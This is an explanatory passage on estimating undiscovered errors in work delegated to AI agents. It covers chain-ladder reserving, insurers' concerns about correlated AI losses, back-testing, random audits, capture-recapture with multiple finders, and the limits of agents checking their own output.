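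Counting causes makes the entries more nearly independent, so the chain ladder and its standard errors work better. But the firm also needs to know how many faulty outputs are still in use, because 90 wrong invoices cost more to correct than one. Multiplying the estimated number of undiscovered causes by the average number of instances per cause can badly overstate this figure, because people tend to find the causes with the most instances first.

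Suppose a cohort has 100 causes with one instance each and 10 causes with 20 instances each. Each instance has a 10% chance of being noticed in the first quarter, and once one is noticed, the firm finds the rest of its group. A cause with one instance therefore has a 10% chance of discovery, and a cause with 20 has an 88% chance. After the quarter, the firm knows of about 19 causes with an average of 10 instances. About 91 causes remain, almost all with a single instance, and they account for about 114 hidden faulty outputs. Multiplying the 91 remaining causes by the known causes' average of 10 would give an estimate of about 900.

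But a large group of errors may be no easier to find than a single one. If all 20 invoices have the same wrong tax rate, a colleague who compares two of them will see nothing odd. The undiscovered causes could then include some that have each produced very many errors.

A log can support counts of both instances and causes if each entry has its own number and a number for its cause. The cause numbers will need revision, because people may discover months later that two apparently unrelated errors came from the same instruction. The count of known causes can therefore fall, while the count of instances falls only when somebody withdraws a false alarm.

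### What insurers say about correlated AI losses

Insurers worry about shared causes because they produce losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million. If a single model failure triggers either all of the claims or none, the expected total is the same but the standard deviation is about $1 billion.

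The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. The insurer WR Berkley had proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI. According to Marketing AI Institute, Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. But by August 2026, QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

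That last report comes from *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), which describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The study distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on the same provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic. Using several providers protects a firm against an outage at one of them but may not protect it against the same mistake in all of them.

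Correlated AI errors may also take longer to notice than a shared software failure. In 2024 a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices, and the owners knew the same day. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) reports the study's warning that the connection between AI errors may not be visible in any single failure and may emerge only as a pattern of claims and complaints at separate organisations. An insurer would by then have recorded the early claims as unrelated and set reserves on that basis.

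The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it records informed opinion and does not measure how often different systems make the same mistake. Claims data can't supply that measurement yet. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which would not rank AI among the 20 largest causes of loss based on its current claims. Allianz expects a wave of claims because losses lag behind the risk. It also says that some AI losses are already recorded under cyber, product liability or other headings. Somebody will therefore have to reclassify those losses, even after the late claims arrive.

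Allianz supports its case with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count of AI incidents, which rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% a year in four such databases. But he cautioned that the figures also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

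Claims can also arrive together because the people making them use the same method. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, by Andrews, describes an analysis of nearly 200 cyber claims by the insurer Coalition. Chatbots appeared in 5% of the web privacy claims, which is at most ten cases, and these claims all followed one format based on a 1969 Florida law. The chatbots may have had no technical flaw in common. Lawyers had found an argument they could reuse, much as a new scanner can find the same kind of bug in many projects.

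The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla are the most skeptical of past claims as a guide. In a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, they say that analyses of loss history become "unreliable indicators" for systemic AI risk. Both companies do business in this market and have an interest in new approaches, but their objection applies directly to a development triangle, which consists entirely of loss history. It applies less to the ordinary, unrelated mistakes that make up most of the invented firm's log.

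Insurers can limit or exclude what they can't estimate, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic correlated losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. A firm can't exclude its own agents' errors, but it can work from scenarios, as Eling recommends to insurers. It would list the instruction files, templates and models that its agents share, and count the tasks that depend on each. If 800 of cohort D's 3,400 tasks used one template, a flaw in it could mean up to 800 hidden errors, about four times the chain ladder's estimate of 191. The firm has no good way to estimate the probability of that, so it should report the scenario next to the estimate and not average the two.

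## Checking the estimate against audits and later discoveries

The invented firm may not know for years how many errors cohort D contained, but it can test its estimate much sooner. It can use the same factors that give 191 hidden errors in D to predict how many of them people will find by the end of March.

### Predicting next quarter's finds

For the existing cohorts, the chain ladder predicts:

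| Cohort | Known in December | Expected by the end of March | New finds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 134 | 149 | 15 | 6 |
| C | 156 | 199 | 43 | 10 |
| D | 130 | 227 | 97 | 17 |
| Total | 420 | 575 | 155 | 21 |

The standard errors use the Poisson version of Mack's formula. Errors in work accepted after December don't count towards the 155, so the firm has to sort its March log by cohort before comparing it with that figure.

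Suppose people find only 90 errors. If errors turn up independently, that is about three standard errors below the prediction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they turn up in groups of four, the standard error doubles to 41 and finding 90 is unremarkable.

Even if luck is ruled out, 90 finds could mean either that there were fewer errors or that people found them more slowly. The 90 finds are 58% of what the firm expected. If people searched at the usual pace, the work probably held about 157 hidden errors in December instead of 271, and 67 remain. If 271 was right and the search was slow, 181 remain. Running the chain ladder again in April won't settle this, because any shortfall lowers its estimate, whatever the cause.

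The split between cohorts gives some evidence of whether D's agents improved or overloaded staff missed more errors. If only D's agents had improved, B and C would still produce about 15 and 43 finds, leaving 32 for D. If overloaded staff had missed the same share everywhere, the counts would be about 9 for B, 25 for C and 56 for D. The clearest difference is in C, but it is less than two standard errors, so the firm should also look at how much checking its staff did that quarter.

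The firm can use cohort A to test the tail factor. The plain chain ladder predicts that the firm will find no more errors in A. The straight-line tail predicts about four next quarter, and the slower curve about seven. A count that small varies by two or three by chance, so the firm would need several quarters to tell the two curves apart, even though their estimates of the eventual total differ by about 400 errors.

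The firm can also run this check on its old data, a practice actuaries call back-testing. In September its factors would have been 1.73 and 1.25, which predict 64 new finds from C and 26 from B in the final quarter. People found 68 from C and 30 from B. They also found ten in A, which the September triangle couldn't predict because no cohort had reached age 4.

### How insurers' forecasts turned out

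American insurers publish their triangles in annual statements, so researchers can back-test on a large scale. *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2019) uses 200 triangles from the 1997 statements, 50 each from personal car, commercial car, workers' compensation and other liability insurance. The later claims figures missing from those triangles came from subsequent statements.

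The monograph includes one commercial car insurer's claims triangle and the later results, so anyone can repeat the test by hand. At the end of 1997, the insurer had recorded $31.9 million of claims for accident years 1989 to 1997. The chain ladder predicts another $3.1 million, but recorded claims grew by $4.3 million. The prediction was too low for each of the five most recent accident years.

Mack's formula gives a standard error of about $1.05 million for this triangle, and the forecast missed by $1.15 million. A miss of about one standard error is common, so one triangle is weak evidence about the formula's accuracy. With 200 triangles, a researcher can record where each outcome fell within its predicted distribution. If the model is right, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of their predicted distributions.

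Meyers found that Mack's model and its main rival, the bootstrap, "do not accurately predict the distribution of outcomes". The bootstrap resamples the triangle's irregularities to simulate thousands of alternative triangles. According to Meyers's 2013 slides, which share the monograph's title, Mack's model for recorded claims (payments plus the estimates on open files) understated how much outcomes vary. On payments alone, both models' forecasts tended to be too high. Allowing for correlation between accident years helped a lot with recorded claims, and the firm's log of discovered errors is more like recorded claims than like payments.

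The test was also easier than real use. The models assume that an insurer's operations haven't changed much, so Meyers chose insurers mainly for steady premiums and steady use of reinsurance. The invented firm would be a poor candidate because it more than triples its delegated work within a year.

Two other back-tests had similar results. Leong, Wang and Chen, in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap of the Paid Chain-Ladder Model*, used three decades of data from hundreds of American companies and found that the bootstrap underestimates the risk in reserves. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (2019) compared several models' forecasts with outcomes up to nine years later, and every model's ranges appeared too narrow.

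As one of two remedies, Leong and colleagues propose widening the range with a benchmark for risks that affect all of a company's claims at once. Firms that use AI agents have no such benchmark, but they can build a crude one by saving every forecast and checking how far it missed. If the misses are typically twice the calculated standard error, the firm should double the standard error.

### Auditing a random sample

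Later discoveries can't reveal errors that nobody notices. To estimate those, somebody has to check work that nobody has complained about.

In the scenario where overloaded staff found only 85 of cohort D's 340 errors, 255 errors are hidden among the 3,315 tasks not known to be wrong. An auditor who checks 300 of these at random should find about 23 errors. The chain ladder's estimate of 128 hidden errors implies about 12, and the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate of 204 implies about 18.

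If the auditor does find 23 errors, the estimated share of faulty tasks is 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 11.2%. That implies about 170 to 370 hidden errors in D. The chain ladder's estimate of 128 is outside this range, and the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is inside it. With 100 audited tasks and eight errors, the range would be about 135 to 500, which barely excludes the chain ladder's figure. Even if an audit of 300 random tasks finds no errors, up to about 1% of the rest, or roughly 33 tasks, could still be faulty.

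The sample has to be random. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking tasks will find more errors per hour, but the firm can't scale up the result. As a compromise, the auditor can sample risky work more heavily and weight the errors to match. Suppose 500 of D's tasks are database migrations. The auditor checks 200 of them and finds 20 errors, then checks 100 of the other 2,815 tasks and finds three. The estimate is 20 × 2.5 + 3 × 28.15, or about 134 hidden errors. Most of that comes from the three errors in the ordinary work, so the estimate is quite uncertain.

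A high audit result may also mean either that people have been slow to find D's errors or that the audit found errors that would never have surfaced in ordinary use. Auditing cohort A helps to distinguish these explanations. The chain ladder predicts no hidden errors in A, so any error the auditor finds there has gone unnoticed for at least nine months. If an audit of 300 of A's 900 apparently sound tasks finds 15 errors, the 900 tasks contain about 45. At the same rate, D would contain about 153 errors of this kind, more than enough to explain the gap between 128 and 255 without any slowdown in discovery.

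### Auditors who make mistakes

Auditors miss errors and raise false alarms. If an auditor detects a share s of the faulty tasks and wrongly flags a share w of the sound ones, the corrected rate is

true rate = (observed rate − w) ÷ (s − w)

If s is 80% and there are no false alarms, the 23 finds imply a true error rate of 9.6%, or about 318 hidden errors. If the false-alarm rate w is 2%, the estimate drops to 241. A small false-alarm rate lowers the estimate this much because the great majority of the audited tasks are sound.

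Both numbers are hard to determine. The researcher who graded 180 agent findings for PROBE, the benchmark by Paina and colleagues, was unsure about 43 of them, nearly a quarter. When the researcher and the panel of AI judges both reached a decision, they disagreed on nine findings, all of which the panel confirmed and the researcher rejected. An AI auditor with the same bias would make the firm's work look worse than it is.

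An AI auditor may also miss most of the errors. The best agent in PROBE found about a fifth of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. If s is 20%, an audit of 300 of D's tasks would find only about five errors. Dividing that count by 20% gives roughly the right total, but the interval for hidden errors runs from about 120 to 640. The search cost only $1,185 for 20 projects, so an AI audit can cover every task and remove some errors, but it is much less useful for estimating how many are left.

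### Counting with two finders

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works for errors if two people search the same work independently. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the two finders find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common. The second finder found half of the first finder's 60 errors, so the 50 errors on the second list are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 100. Together the finders found 80, which leaves about 20 that neither found. This method needs no error log and no assumption about how quickly errors are discovered.

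The two finders can also be a company and outsiders. Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014), a series of blog posts by a Microsoft data scientist, compares the bugs each finds. The estimated total is the internal count times the external count, divided by the number of shared bugs. With 40 internal bugs, 20 external ones and four shared, that gives 200. The series gets 100 because it divides the four shared bugs by the 20 external ones. It should divide by the 40 internal ones to estimate the share of all bugs that outsiders find, so the number still hidden is 144, not 44.

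When the two sources share few bugs, one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. With three shared bugs instead of four, the total would be 267, and with five it would be 160. Microsoft Research recommends at least ten bugs from each source and three or four shared ones, and even then treats the result as accurate only to within a factor of about two. It also calls relying on bugs that customers have found "rather embarrassing".

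Nobody can find a bug again after someone has fixed it, so repairs make the overlap between finders too small and the estimate too high. Microsoft Research derives a correction with differential equations, but also shows that the simple formula holds if all the bugs counted are still open and were found well within the usual repair time. A firm could avoid the problem by giving both finders the same frozen copy of the work.

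Another option is to plant errors and use them in place of the first finder's list. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), which also cites the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In the earlier example, the estimate from planted errors was 325, but if people had found only 25% of the real errors, the 130 finds would imply a total of 520. Errors copied from those that took months to surface in earlier cohorts would probably make better plants than invented ones.

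### Finders with the same blind spots

The formula assumes that an error one finder missed is as easy for the other to find as any other error. In practice, both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

Suppose the work contains 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each finder finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 90 errors. Their lists share 64 easy errors and one hard one, so the formula gives an estimated total of 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125. Together they find 115, so the estimate implies that only about ten errors remain, although 85 are still undiscovered.

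Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents whose defects were already known and which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas they tried was accurate enough. With four or five, the best formula allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and its typical error was between 5% and 16% of the total. A firm with only two auditors should treat the result as a lower limit.

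Running an AI agent repeatedly is a cheap way to add finders, but the runs are not independent. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times on the same code. On average, 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another, compared with 63% for Muse Spark. One Luna run produced about 2,640 distinct findings, so the formula for two runs gives an estimated total of 2,640 ÷ 0.57, or about 4,600. But the ten runs together reported 7,472, with the last five adding almost 1,800. The same calculation for Muse Spark gives 12,300, but its five runs reported 15,233.

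More runs would not fix this. Paina and colleagues fitted two models that assume a limited number of findings, and both fitted badly. The best-fitting model has no limit, because it combines a core of findings that recur in most runs with an endless supply of rare ones. Real code contains a finite number of bugs, so as runs add up, a growing share of new findings must be false alarms.

The choice of second finder affects the estimate far more than the number of runs does. Luna found 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Using the maintainers as the second finder gives a total of about 35,000 bugs (Luna's 2,640 ÷ 0.076), more than seven times the estimate of 4,600 from two Luna runs. Within the same type of bug, Luna's runs overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. The 4,600 estimate is too low because the runs tend to miss the same bugs. The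 35,000 estimate may be too high because agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs, so they overlap less than two independent searches would.

A model from another company may not help much either. Other models found a maintainer-fixed bug only 5% of the time when all nine Luna runs had missed it, but 87% of the time when all nine had found it. If the models' successes had been related only because some types of bug are easier to find than others, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

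### Agents checking their own work

The agent that did the work is probably the worst choice of second finder. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of code changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it. The median gap between them was 88 days. They gave eleven AI models the task behind each first change, without mentioning the defect, and tested whether the models' code avoided it.

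On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. About three-quarters of the patches that passed the original task's tests, and that a firm might therefore have accepted, failed the tests for the later defect. The share would be lower for ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues chose tasks on which human developers had made a mistake that reviewers missed.

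When Patel and colleagues described a defect to five of the models, the models repaired it 91% of the time. Without the description, the same five completed the task and avoided the defect 20% of the time. In one example, a change made a program read a list of values twice when the source could supply it only once. The repair took one line, but all eleven models missed the problem.

Asking an agent to review its own finished patch helped somewhat. The share of Claude Opus 5's patches that completed the original task without the defect rose from 24.5% to 35.9%, but the share that completed the task at all fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, because some of the extra changes broke working code. Among patches that passed the original tests, the share with the defect fell from about two-thirds to about half. A firm that used self-review as its second finder would see a large overlap between the errors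 each finder caught and conclude that few errors remained.

A better pair of finders would use different methods. One might read the agent's output while the other redoes the task from the original materials or uses the result as a customer would. Paina and colleagues found that the bugs maintainers fixed were more likely to need a particular computer setup, or a person looking at the output, to be noticed. Agents that only read code would have trouble finding such bugs.

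### Using the range

The firm in the slow-discovery scenario now has three estimates of the hidden errors in cohort D: 128 from the chain ladder, 204 from Bornhuetter–Ferguson and 170 to 370 from the audit. Averaging them would make little sense, because the chain ladder's estimate is below the audit's range. The firm can instead ask whether a decision would be the same at every number in that range.

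The first decision is how much more to audit. If checking a task takes half an hour, the audit's range implies that finding each error takes about 4.5 to 10 hours. If a hidden error creates 20 hours of work for the firm on average, checking the rest of cohort D is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If it creates six hours of work, checking is worthwhile only if finding an error takes less than six hours, and a larger sample would be a sensible next step to narrow the range. Averages can mislead, though, because one terrible problem may matter more than many small ones, as DevelopSense, a website about software testing, points out. The firm should therefore check the tasks that could do the most damage first.

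The firm can also use the range to limit how much work it delegates. Suppose it will tolerate at most 300 hidden errors at a time. If 10% of tasks contain errors and the average delay is one quarter, the queueing result implies that the firm can delegate a steady 3,000 tasks a quarter. If the average delay could be as long as two quarters, the limit is 1,500. Halving the delay raises the limit as much as halving the error rate, and the firm may find faster checking easier to arrange than a better model.

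When a figure decides budgets or limits, people have a reason to want it low. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors who work to fixed thresholds may be tempted to find only "a passing number of defects". The chain ladder increases the effect of underreporting, because leaving ten errors in D out of the log also removes the 15 hidden errors that the method would have inferred from them. A manager could also lower the estimate by choosing a smaller tail factor, a stricter definition of an error or a more optimistic expected rate, and could defend any of these choices.

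The firm can guard against this by fixing those choices before each quarter ends and having someone outside the delegating team draw the audit sample. It should also publish each forecast next to the number of errors people later found. If forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, four in a row would be too low only about one time in 16.
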